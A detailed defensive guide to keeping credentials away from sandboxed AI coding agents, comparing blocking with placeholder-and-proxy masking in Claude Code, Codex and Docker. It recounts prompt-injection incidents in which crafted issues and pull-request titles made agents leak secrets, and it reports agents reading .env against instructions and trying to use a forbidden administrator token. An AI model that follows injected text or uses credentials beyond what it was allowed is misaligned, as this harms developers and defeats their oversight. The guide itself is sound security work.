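# Masking versus blocking access to credential files for sandboxed AI coding agents

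## Why coding agents can read credentials, and what blocking and masking mean

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and change software. It reads a project's files, runs commands and checks the results, repeating these steps until the task is finished. Much of this work involves services that require credentials, such as code hosts, package registries and cloud providers. A credential is a secret value, such as an API key, token, password or private key, that lets its holder act on the service. Developers keep many of their credentials as plain text on the machine where the agent runs. Blocking protects a credential by making it unreadable or absent. Masking replaces the credential with a harmless placeholder, and a program that the agent cannot access adds the real value to approved requests.

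### The model, the harness and the user's access

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results and repeats. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses of this kind.

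Suppose a developer types "find out why the login test fails". The model responds with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests in a shell and includes the output in its next request to the model. If the model then requests a source file, the harness usually fetches it with built-in file tools. These tools read, search and edit files without a shell, so they may run outside a sandbox meant for shell commands.

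A coding agent can read credentials without anyone giving it a password, because operating systems grant file access by user account. A new process normally inherits the account and the environment variables (named values that programs read at start-up) of the process that launched it. A harness that a developer starts from a terminal can therefore open every file the developer can open, and so can each command it runs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this default access with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that the default should be lack of access.

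A sandbox uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to limit what a process can read, write and connect to, but it does not necessarily hide credentials. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, it restricts a command's writes to a few directories but still lets the command read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. It has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name them.

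### Five credentials on one machine

The following machine serves as the running example. Its developer has installed a coding agent and holds five credentials.

| Credential | Where it sits | What it lets its holder do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, a settings file of GitHub's command-line tool, `gh` | Read and change repositories |
| npm token | The environment variable `NPM_TOKEN` | Download private JavaScript packages, and perhaps publish new versions |
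| AWS key pair | `~/.aws/credentials` (AWS tools also accept the pair as environment variables) | Sign requests to Amazon's cloud |
| SSH private key | A file under `~/.ssh` | Log in to servers and push code |
| Database password | Inside `DATABASE_URL`, a connection string in the project's `.env` file | Read and change the database |

Martin Paul Eve explains on the blog eve.gd why `.env` files are so common. By a popular convention, programs read their configuration from environment variables, and a `.env` file is the easiest way to set those variables on a developer's own machine. Ideally the file would hold only test credentials, but smaller services often have no test mode, so the keys in it may well be live.

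### Three harms

A credential within the agent's reach can cause three different harms, and a protection can stop one of them while leaving another untouched.

The mildest consequence is that the secret enters the model's context and the session records. If the agent prints `.env` to find the name of the database, the harness passes the whole output to the model, including the password. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs on the developer's machine but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network to interact with the model. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code keeps unencrypted session transcripts on that machine, for 30 days by default, and that a value from a `.env` file goes into them whenever a tool reads that file. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), secret scanners built for source code do not cover this channel.

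These records are sometimes published or stolen. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in public copies of a settings file in which Claude Code stores a user's standing approvals. Apiiro found another 1,160 in git history, in a shared settings file and in agent transcripts that people had committed to their repositories. In a worse case, an attacker copied a store of agent session records that the coding-tool company Cursor kept for model training, according to Foma's (2026) summary of the company's incident update. A small number of the records, affecting less than 0.01% of customers, contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's internal systems.

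By then, the Cursor case had led to the next harm, in which an outsider obtains the secret. Most of the credentials in the table are bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that the holder can use them from any machine and for anything the secret permits. Ending the agent's session doesn't prevent this, so the owner has to revoke the credential.

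The remaining harm is an unwanted action, which does not require anyone to learn the secret. An agent with a working GitHub token can delete a branch whether or not the token's value ever appeared in its context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from secret to damage into five stages: someone introduces the secret, copies of it spread, something triggers its disclosure or misuse, the credential authorises an action, and the credential stays valid afterwards. Keeping the secret away from the agent removes the first two stages but does little about the last two, since an agent that holds no secret can still order a destructive operation that the service accepts. The paper, whose authors work for a company that sells a credential vault, scores risks on a scale up to 25 before and after adding the vault. The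 risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the risk from a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the authors' own judgments, but a smaller reduction in the second risk is expected because the vault hides the secret without reducing the connection's privileges.

### Over-helpfulness and prompt injection

Agents often expose credentials without an attacker being involved. Docker describes an agent that has to connect a program to an outside service and opens `.env` to see what the key is called. This puts the live key in the model's context, and it can then end up in a test file or a commit. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead and leaked live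 passwords.

An experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) accidentally exposed API keys. Every agent under test had keys for four AI companies in its environment, and in one run an agent listed its environment and printed all four. No agent used another company's key.

In a prompt injection, an attacker uses text in a file, web page or tool result to steer the agent into following the attacker's instructions. Coding agents read a lot of text that strangers can write, including bug reports, pull-request titles and the documentation of other people's packages. In a 2025 case that Ganesan recounts, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. A single token covered every repository the user could reach. In a 2026 case known as Comment and Control, a crafted pull-request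 title made several agents running in automated build systems leak the secrets in their environments. Filtering such text does not reliably prevent these attacks. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection, none of which proved robust.

### Malicious packages: the s1ngularity attack

A malicious software package can read credentials without going through the model, because installing a package often runs code from it. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million weekly installs, on the npm package registry. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, the attackers had stolen the project's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in its GitHub automation. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours. On installation, a script searched the machine for sensitive data,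 tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help with the search, and uploaded the results to a public repository with the GitHub command-line tool. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), adds that the repository appeared under the victim's own account. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the severity as 9.6, or critical.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans code for secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. The 1,079 figure is a count of repositories, although GitGuardian's summary and Ganesan's table both label it as machines, and some victims had several repositories. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories exposed this way, while *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports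 more than 6,700.

AI tools contributed little to the theft, although they drew much of the attention. Of 366 systems where the script called an AI tool, GitGuardian found that only 95 produced the list of files the script had requested. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to models that refused. Wiz saw refusals in almost a quarter of the Claude interactions and also found other causes, such as accounts without credit and searches that covered only Nx's own directory. Among some 20,000 stolen files, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. The script had collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens directly.

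On the example machine, the script would have stolen the GitHub and npm tokens even if the agent had refused to take part. The sandbox's limits apply to the script if the agent installs the package inside the sandbox, but not if the developer installs it from an ordinary terminal.

### The scale of exposure

The s1ngularity attack, the malicious issue and Comment and Control are three of five incidents that Ganesan analyses. Another entry groups several exploits of coding agents from 2025 and 2026, in which crafted branch names extracted tokens and settings files in a repository bypassed the agents' trust prompts. The last is Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to spread into packages that its victims maintained. Ganesan finds four classes of failure across the five:

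- **Ambient bearer secrets.** The agent, its subprocesses and any other code on the machine can read the credentials, which work from anywhere.
- **In-agent controls.** The safeguards run inside the process that they are supposed to restrain, so content that subverts the agent can subvert them too.
- **Over-broad scope.** The credentials permit far more than the task needs, and last far longer.
- **Missing attribution.** The service cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's.

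Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they cannot be used to estimate how often each failure occurs. To give a sense of scale, Ganesan cites surveys, including one of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) reported that 88% of these servers need credentials and that 53% rely on long-lived static secrets such as API keys. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a protocol that can issue limited, expiring tokens instead.

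GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81%, to about 1.28 million. Configuration files for MCP held 24,008 distinct secrets, of which GitGuardian confirmed 2,117 as valid. The number of public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so leaks per commit fell slightly, and the overall rise reflects the growth in commits.

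Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets more often than public commits in general (3.2% against 1.5%), but that comparison does not isolate the agent's effect. People may use agents more on projects that need many API keys, and GitGuardian stresses that developers still decide what to accept and publish. Its data from a later wave of Shai-Hulud shows more directly what a thief finds on a compromised machine. It covers 294,842 copies of secrets on 6,943 machines, or about 42 per machine. Automated build machines made up 59% of the machines.

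### Why "do not read .env" is not a barrier

Telling an agent not to read credentials does not reliably stop it. Most harnesses load a file of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each session. Eve reports that a colleague's `AGENTS.md` told Claude not to read the `.env` file, and that Claude read it anyway. Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model receives the instruction as text, alongside the task and whatever else the agent has read, and may give more weight to something else. A package's install script doesn't receive the instruction, so the instruction can't stop the script from reading credentials.

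Dhuri compared advice with enforcement by giving three coding agents small projects that included opportunities to do something forbidden, such as calling an off-limits route on a mock web service or using a powerful token left beside an expired one. Some runs included a 278-word rules file, but in all of them a filter with no model in it, which Dhuri calls a gate, stood in front of the service. The agents attempted a forbidden action only five times in 90 steps, three without the rules and two with them. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every one.

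The rules may still have had some influence, though five runs per condition are too few to establish an effect. Without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs. With the file, that token reached the service in none of the five runs, but in one of them the agent tried an administrator's token from a backup file and the gate stopped it. Even if the file made misuse less likely, the gate was still needed to block that attempt. An instruction is worth writing to reduce the risk, but a live database password needs protection like the gate.

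A harness's permission rules decide which actions the agent may take without asking, whereas a sandbox sets the boundary that the operating system enforces. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that permission rules and sandboxes fail independently. A rule against opening `.env` with the file-reading tool does not by itself stop a script from opening the same file.

### Blocking, masking and the empty overlay

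Blocking means that no usable value is available inside the sandbox. Anthropic's setting for this is "deny". With it, the operating system stops sandboxed commands from reading the listed files, and Claude Code removes the listed variables before each command starts. On the example machine, blocking `hosts.yml` leaves `gh` logged out. A malicious script in the sandbox cannot take the token from that file, but the agent also cannot use that token to open a pull request.

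With masking, the agent can still open the pull request. Inside the sandbox, `gh` reads a copy of `hosts.yml` with a placeholder in place of the token (Anthropic and Docker both call this placeholder a sentinel). `gh` includes the placeholder in its request to GitHub, which goes through the sandbox proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles its network traffic. The proxy decrypts the request (TLS termination), replaces the placeholder with the real token, and sends the request on to GitHub.

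The domain allowlist names the hosts that sandboxed processes may connect to, and host binding restricts the hosts for which the proxy will replace a placeholder with the real credential. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker gets a useless string. An injected instruction could still make the agent delete a branch on GitHub, because the proxy would supply the real token for that request.

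"Masking" also has an older meaning. Container administrators say they mask a file when they cover it with an empty one, so that a program opening `.env` finds nothing in it. This empty overlay counts as a form of blocking because it supplies no placeholder and no proxy adds a real value later. The program sees an empty file where it might otherwise get an error. From here on, masking means only the combination of placeholder and proxy.

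Blocking and masking can each fail closed or fail open. A protection fails closed if the credential stays hidden but the task fails, as when GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects it. It fails open if the real value becomes readable, in which case the task usually succeeds and nobody notices. Testers can check which has happened without risking a live secret by planting a fake credential, called a canary, where the real one would be.

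## Blocking: denying access to credential files and variables

Blocking can happen at three points. The harness can block its own tools, but not other programs, from opening a credential file. The operating system can block every process in the sandbox from opening it. Or the developer can run the agent in a container or virtual machine that never received the credential. Each option gives stronger protection than the one before, and the last is the strongest because there is no credential for any program to read.

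### Ignore files and permission rules

The lightest form of blocking is a list of files for the harness to skip. Docker's agent software reads this list from `.agentsignore`, which uses the same pattern syntax as git's `.gitignore`. According to Docker's *Ignoring files*, the agent's file tools leave matching files out of directory listings and searches, and refuse to read, write or edit them. The tools resolve a path to its true location before comparing it with the list, so a symbolic link or an unusual spelling doesn't get around the refusal. A `.gitignore` entry hides a file from listings, but the read tool still opens the file on request, so keeping `.env` out of git doesn't protect it from the agent.

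Docker warns that `.agentsignore` "is not a sandbox". The agent can run shell commands that the file tools don't inspect, and those commands can print `.env`. Docker also turns the ignore list into permission rules, but describes these as best-effort because they compare the text of the model's request without resolving the path first. An ignore file therefore helps when an agent opens `.env` to look up the name of a key, but it doesn't stop a package's install script from reading `.env`.

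Claude Code's permission rules have a similar reach, but they also apply inside its sandbox. Anthropic explains that Claude Code uses its "Read deny" permission rules when it builds the sandbox, so a rule against reading `.env` covers both the built-in Read tool and, if the sandbox is on, shell commands. A sandbox `denyRead` rule does not stop the Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox. A developer who lists `.env` only in the sandbox settings therefore leaves the most obvious way of reading the file open.

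### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

An operating-system rule applies to a running process, no matter which command started it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file. Child processes, such as a package's install script, inherit their parent's limits.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox. The harness starts each command under a profile, a set of rules that allow or deny operations on particular paths. When the command tries to open a denied file, the kernel returns the error "Operation not permitted". The file's name can still appear in a directory listing, so anyone who reads the error can tell that the file exists and that a rule blocks access to it.

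On Linux, both harnesses use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file system. Bubblewrap starts from an empty directory tree and mounts (attaches at a chosen path) whatever the process may see. To keep most of the disk readable, a harness can mount the whole disk and then mount an empty overlay, which is an empty file or directory, on top of each credential. An empty directory over `~/.ssh` hides the private key, and an ordinary empty file over `.env` makes the file look blank.

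What a program sees when it opens a covered credential file depends on the cover and the sandboxing tool. Container administrators often use `/dev/null`, a device that always reads as empty, as the cover. In a Docker container, the program finds an empty file. Under bubblewrap, it usually gets "Permission denied" because bubblewrap's ordinary mounts do not allow access to devices.

Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel since 2021, uses an allowlist. A program specifies which kinds of access to restrict, such as reading files, lists the directories where that access stays allowed, and applies the restriction to itself. The kernel then refuses those operations everywhere else for that process and all its children. The process cannot loosen the restriction. If it tries to read a file outside those directories, it gets "Permission denied".

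Landlock rules only grant access, so they cannot hide one file, such as `.env`, inside a readable project directory. To block that file, the sandbox would have to grant access to every other file in the project separately. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Landlock as a compatibility fallback in Codex, for cases such as containers that restrict bubblewrap. If the available mechanism cannot enforce a mix of readable and hidden paths, Codex rejects the policy.

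| Protection | What a program finds when it opens the credential file |
|---|---|
| Ignore file or permission rule | The file tool refuses, but a shell command reads the file normally |
| Seatbelt | "Operation not permitted" |
| Bubblewrap, with an ordinary empty file as the cover | An empty file |
| Bubblewrap, with an empty directory over the parent | No such file |
| Bubblewrap, with an unreadable cover or `/dev/null` | "Permission denied" |
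| Landlock | "Permission denied" |
| Container or virtual machine without the credential | No such file |

An error is often more helpful than an empty file. With an empty `.env`, the application on the example machine starts normally and fails later, when it looks for `DATABASE_URL`. The agent may conclude that nobody has configured the project and write a new configuration. It may also search for the value elsewhere, as the coding assistant in Udinmwen's account did when it could not find its configuration file. A line in `AGENTS.md` saying that `.env` is intentionally off limits can help prevent this, although it doesn't block access itself.

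### Listing credentials or closing the home directory

The simplest configuration is a denylist, which names the credentials to hide and leaves everything else readable. One example from Anthropic blocks `~/.aws/credentials` and all of `~/.ssh`, and removes the variables `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN`. Used unchanged on the example machine, it would protect three of the five credentials. The GitHub token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` and the database password in `.env` would remain readable. Claude Code has no built-in credential list, so it wouldn't block the ones the denylist misses.

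Few developers could list from memory every file that needs blocking. A home directory may hold registry passwords in `~/.docker/config.json`, cluster logins in `~/.kube/config`, tokens saved in shell history, and secrets in the harness's own session transcripts. New tools add more credential files, and a copy of a key in another folder needs its own rule.

The alternative is to block the entire home directory and then allow access to the project directory. This covers credential files that the developer has forgotten or never knew about. It also makes mistakes easier to notice, because if the developer forgets to allow a path that a command needs, the command fails and the developer finds out the same day. With a denylist, a forgotten credential file stays readable, usually without any sign of trouble.

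The stricter setting causes those failures because many developers install language runtimes, package caches and command-line tools under their home directory, and git keeps the user's name and preferences there in `~/.gitconfig`. Each of these needs its own exception before builds run normally. Network allowlists need similar configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default policy in its agent sandbox, OpenShell, works for Claude Code without changes but does not cover Codex at all. The sandbox's proxy rejects Codex's calls to its model until the user writes a policy naming OpenAI's hosts and Codex's program files.

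The stricter setting is worth the initial trouble on a machine with live credentials. It still needs a separate rule to block `.env`, because that file is inside the project directory, where access is allowed again.

### A worked example in Claude Code

Suppose the project on the example machine is in `~/code/shop`. The developer puts these settings in the project's own settings file, `.claude/settings.json`:

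```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

When rules overlap, Claude Code applies the one with the narrower path. The order of the entries makes no difference.

| File | Rules that match | Result for shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` | Deny `~/` | Blocked |
| `~/code/shop/login.js` | Deny `~/`, allow `~/code/shop` | Readable, because the project is the narrower path |
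| `~/code/shop/.env` | Deny `~/`, allow `~/code/shop`, deny `~/code/shop/.env` | Blocked, because the file itself is narrower still |
| `/etc/hosts` | None | Readable by default |

In a project's settings, the dot in `allowRead` stands for the project directory. In the user's own settings file, it would stand for `~/.claude`, so the project would stay blocked. Claude Code also has a setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that stops sandboxed commands from reading the home directories and mounted volumes but keeps the working directories readable, without any path rules.

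### Why any file can add a denial and none can remove one

Claude Code reads settings from four files. The user file applies to all of one person's projects, the project and local files to a single project, and the managed file to a whole organisation. A project file often comes with a repository that somebody else wrote.

Claude Code keeps its "deny" entries for secrets in a separate `credentials` block. It combines the entries from every settings file the session loads, and no file can cancel an entry that another file added. For example, if the organisation's settings deny `~/.aws/credentials`, the developer's deny `~/.ssh` and the project's deny `NPM_TOKEN`, all three denials apply.

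A repository can add denials but not remove them, because the two changes carry different risks. An extra denial can only reduce access, so the worst a hostile or careless repository can do by adding one is break a task. If a repository could remove denials, cloning it would be enough to expose the developer's AWS keys.

Ordinary path rules are less strict because Claude Code also merges `allowRead` entries from the different files, so a narrow entry in one file can allow access to part of a directory that another file blocks. An organisation can prevent this with the managed setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore every `allowRead` entry outside the managed file.

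File denials also depend on the sandbox's file system isolation. A user can turn this isolation off and keep only the network limits. Denied files then become readable again, although Claude Code still removes the denied variables. A project's settings cannot turn the isolation off, and neither can the user's settings if the managed file denies any credential file.

If bubblewrap is not installed, or the platform does not support the sandbox, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Anyone who relies on blocking should turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at start-up instead.

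### Deny rules in Codex

Codex implements the same ideas in permission profiles, which OpenAI labels as beta. A profile sets each path to `read`, `write` or `deny`. A `deny` entry blocks both reading and writing. As in Claude Code, a more specific path overrides a broader one, and `deny` takes precedence when two entries name the same path.

A profile for the example machine can close the whole disk, which goes further than closing the home directory:

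```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile builds on `:workspace`, a built-in profile that lets commands write in the project and in temporary directories. The `:root` entry denies access to the disk, and `:minimal` restores access to the system files that common tools need. The last line denies access to files anywhere in the project whose names end in `.env`. `.env.local` does not match that pattern, so it needs another line.

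Patterns can miss files on Linux and Windows. A bubblewrap mount can only cover an existing file, so Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox. The depth setting limits this search, and a `.env` file below the limit stays readable. OpenAI notes that a deeper search adds work at start-up. A file that a command creates after the search also stays readable while that command runs. For a credential with a fixed location, an exact path avoids the search and its depth limit. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the pattern each time a process opens a file.

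Permission profiles do not combine with Codex's older `sandbox_mode` setting. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally follows that setting and ignores the default profile, including its deny rules. The exception is when an organisation manages the list of permitted profiles.

If Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected profile, Codex refuses to run the command, which is stricter than Claude Code's default behavior. The profiles apply only to local sandboxed commands. MCP servers, app connectors and commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls.

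### Removing environment variables

File rules do not protect the npm token because the example machine keeps it in the environment variable `NPM_TOKEN`. A new process normally inherits its variables from the process that launched it, so a harness blocks a variable by not passing it on.

In Claude Code, the "deny" mode removes a variable only from sandboxed shell commands. Other programs that Claude Code starts, such as local MCP servers, still receive it unless the user also sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which strips credentials from every process Claude Code launches.

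Codex passes on all variables by default, but it can work from an allowlist. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends starting from no variables, or from a small core set, then adding what the task needs. Codex also has an automatic filter that removes any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. On the example machine, the filter would catch `NPM_TOKEN` and the usual AWS variables, but it would miss `DATABASE_URL` if the developer had exported it, because nothing in that name suggests a password.

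The filter's default setting has changed. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed it as on by default. By September, the Chinese version of the same file, OpenAI's *示例配置*, listed it as off by default. Older guides describe the earlier default, so a developer who follows one may believe Codex strips tokens when it passes them all on. Setting `ignore_default_excludes = false` in the configuration turns the filter on under either default.

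Removing a variable helps only if no readable file contains the same value. Many developers set `NPM_TOKEN` in a shell start-up file, and a login shell that reads this file inside the sandbox will set the variable again. Codex allows login shells unless the user sets `allow_login_shell` to `false`. Blocking access to the home directory is more thorough because it also makes the start-up file unreadable.

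### Leaving the credential out of the machine

The strongest form of blocking is to run the agent on a machine that has never held the credential. In a container or virtual machine, the agent can access only the files and variables that someone put there. If nobody copied `~/.aws/credentials` into it, protecting that file doesn't depend on a correct path rule. A flaw in the host's kernel is more likely to let a process escape from a container, which shares that kernel, than from a virtual machine, which has its own.

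Running the whole harness inside such a machine also puts file tools, MCP servers and other helper programs within the same boundary as shell commands. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for anyone who wants a single boundary around all of them. The harness still has to log in to its model provider, so one credential usually remains inside.

A container's protection depends on which files the developer makes available in it. Mounting the host's home directory exposes every credential stored there. Mounting only `~/code/shop` is much safer but still exposes the project's `.env`. A fresh clone of the repository usually avoids this problem because most projects keep `.env` out of git. A developer who needs to mount the working copy can mount an empty file over `.env`.

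Some tasks need a credential only at the beginning. The cloud version of Codex runs setup as a separate phase before the agent starts work, and OpenAI says it removes user-configured secrets between the two phases. In the running example, a setup script could use the npm token to download the project's private packages, and the agent could then build and test the code without the token. The script must not save the token to a configuration file, because the token would still be there during the agent phase.

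### What blocking breaks

If the developer blocks all five credentials on the example machine, the agent can still edit code and run any test that needs no outside service, but it can't use any of the five logins.

| Blocked credential | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token in `hosts.yml` | `gh` behaves as if logged out, so the agent cannot open a pull request or read a private issue | Commits, branches and comparisons in the local repository |
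| `NPM_TOKEN` | Downloading private packages and publishing new versions | Packages already installed |
| AWS key pair | AWS tools report that they cannot find credentials | Tests against a simulated AWS service |
| SSH private key | `git fetch`, `git pull` and `git push` to an SSH address | All local git commands |
| Database password in `.env` | Running the application against its database | Tests that need no database |

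Blocking all of `~/.ssh` denies access to both the private key and `known_hosts`, a list of servers that the developer has already accepted. Without this list, SSH may refuse to connect before it tries to log in. Denying access to only the private key file avoids this extra failure.

When a tool fails because a credential is blocked, the error message seldom shows why. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes tools that needed `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` and reported only "authentication failed" after Codex's filter had removed the variable. A developer who suspects an expired token may then replace a valid one.

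The opposite mistake, blaming a blocked credential for an unrelated failure, is more dangerous because unblocking the credential exposes it without fixing the tool. In Claude Code on macOS, git cannot use an SSH address from inside the sandbox even when the key is readable, and `gh` may fail to verify GitHub's TLS certificate. On every platform, most database drivers cannot connect from inside the sandbox because they ignore the proxy that all traffic must pass through.

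Claude Code can also run selected commands outside the sandbox with the `excludedCommands` setting. An entry such as `gh *` restores GitHub access, but every matching command then runs with the developer's full access and stored logins, which undoes the blocking for that tool. Anthropic advises using narrow patterns and warns that Claude may be able to rewrite an excluded script in the working directory before running it. If the agent needs GitHub only to publish finished work, the developer can keep the token blocked and run `git push` and `gh pr create` from an ordinary terminal.

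## Masking: giving the agent a placeholder and adding the real key at the proxy

If the GitHub token is blocked, the developer has to run `gh pr create` by hand. With masking, the agent can run the command without holding the real token. Anthropic suggests this kind of separation, with a security boundary between the agent and the credentials, for deployments that need more than Claude Code's default protection.

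### One request from start to finish

Suppose the example machine runs Linux. To mask the GitHub token, the developer adds these settings to the user settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["api.github.com"],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        {
          "path": "~/.config/gh/hosts.yml",
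          "mode": "mask",
          "extract": "oauth_token:\\s*(\\S+)",
          "maskDuplicates": true,
          "onExtractNoMatch": "deny",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `extract` pattern finds the token in the file, and its parentheses mark the part to replace. `injectHosts` names the hosts that may receive the real token. `tlsTerminate` allows the proxy to decrypt requests. When the agent opens a pull request, the following happens:

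1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and makes a copy of `hosts.yml` with the placeholder where the token was.
2. The agent runs `gh pr create` in the sandbox. `gh` opens `hosts.yml` at its usual path, and the sandbox gives it the copy.
3. `gh` writes the placeholder into the request's `Authorization` header and connects to the proxy, whose address it finds in an environment variable. On Linux, the sandbox has no other route to the network.
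4. The proxy checks that the domain allowlist includes `api.github.com`.
5. The proxy terminates TLS.
6. The proxy finds the placeholder, checks that `injectHosts` includes this host, and puts the real token in its place.
7. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which sees an ordinary request with a valid token.

The real file might look like this (all the values here are invented):

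```yaml
github.com:
    users:
        dana:
            oauth_token: gho_realTokenExample
    git_protocol: https
    oauth_token: gho_realTokenExample
    user: dana
```

Inside the sandbox, `gh` reads this:

```yaml
github.com:
    users:
        dana:
            oauth_token: sentinel-4e91c7
    git_protocol: https
    oauth_token: sentinel-4e91c7
    user: dana
```

`gh` can store the same token twice, once for the host and once under the user's name. The `maskDuplicates` setting replaces all other copies of the value that the pattern found.

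The request changes in one place. `gh` sends:

```http
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: token sentinel-4e91c7
```

GitHub receives:

```http
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: token gho_realTokenExample
```

Because `gh` never holds the real token, it can't print the token in an error message or debug log. If the agent prints `hosts.yml` from the shell, the model and the session transcript get only the placeholder. Each session has its own placeholder, so a copy in an old transcript is useless to anyone who finds it.

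As with blocking, these settings don't stop Claude Code's Read tool from returning the real `hosts.yml`. A permission rule would, but such rules also apply to shell commands, so the developer should check that `gh` can still read its copy after adding the rule.

### Why the proxy needs its own certificate authority

TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, is designed to stop anyone between a program and a server from reading or changing their traffic. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the requested hostname against the allowlist and passes the encrypted data along unread, so it can't replace a placeholder inside that data. If the developer masks a token but doesn't set `tlsTerminate`, the login fails closed, and `claude doctor` warns that TLS termination is unavailable.

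To read the request, the proxy has to act as the server. When `gh` connects, the server must present a certificate proving that it is `api.github.com`. The proxy can't use GitHub's certificate because only GitHub has the matching private key. Instead, it issues a certificate for that name and signs it with its own certificate authority (CA), a key pair used to sign certificates. `gh` accepts the certificate only if it trusts that CA.

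Grepular's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* describes a small version of this arrangement for Claude in a Podman container. A second container runs mitmproxy, an open-source program for intercepting web traffic. The tool creates a certificate authority for mitmproxy and adds it to the trusted authorities in the agent's container. Only programs in that container, and no others on the machine, then accept mitmproxy's certificates.

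That restriction matters because anyone with the CA's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust the CA. The sandbox should trust the proxy's CA, but the developer's browser doesn't need to. The private key must also stay out of the sandbox. If the `tlsTerminate` setting is empty, as in the example, Claude Code generates a CA that lasts for one session. An organisation can supply its own certificate and key files instead, but that key file is then another credential on the machine and needs its own "deny" entry.

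Because the proxy terminates TLS, `gh` no longer checks GitHub's real certificate, so the proxy has to do that before it sends the token. The proxy also has access to the contents of every request it decrypts, including source code and data unrelated to credentials, so a flaw in the proxy could expose much more than the tokens it holds.

Some programs reject the proxy's certificate because they use their own list of certificate authorities or accept only one particular certificate. Their requests fail, but the credential stays hidden. Turning off certificate checks is a poor fix because the program would then accept a false certificate from anyone.

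The proxy doesn't need to decrypt plain HTTP requests, but it can't verify the server, and the credential would cross the network unencrypted. Claude Code doesn't add real credentials to plain HTTP requests unless the user sets `allowPlaintextInject`, which Anthropic advises leaving off outside trusted test networks.

### Replacing a placeholder or overwriting a header

In the example, the proxy searches the request for a known placeholder. A proxy can instead overwrite the authentication header, regardless of what the agent sent. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's tool for running coding agents in isolation, offers both designs and overwrites the header for the services it knows.

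To give an agent access to GitHub this way, the developer runs one command on the host, outside the sandbox:

```console
sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'
```

According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy on the host runs `gh auth token` when it needs the real value and keeps the result for 55 minutes by default. The developer can also store a fixed value, which Docker puts in the operating system's keychain or, on a Linux machine without one, in a file protected only by file permissions. Inside the sandbox, the agent sees a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.

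When a program in the sandbox sends an HTTPS request to `api.github.com`, the proxy matches the host to its GitHub service and replaces whatever is in the authentication header with the real token. The sandbox still holds a placeholder value because some programs won't start when a variable such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` is empty.

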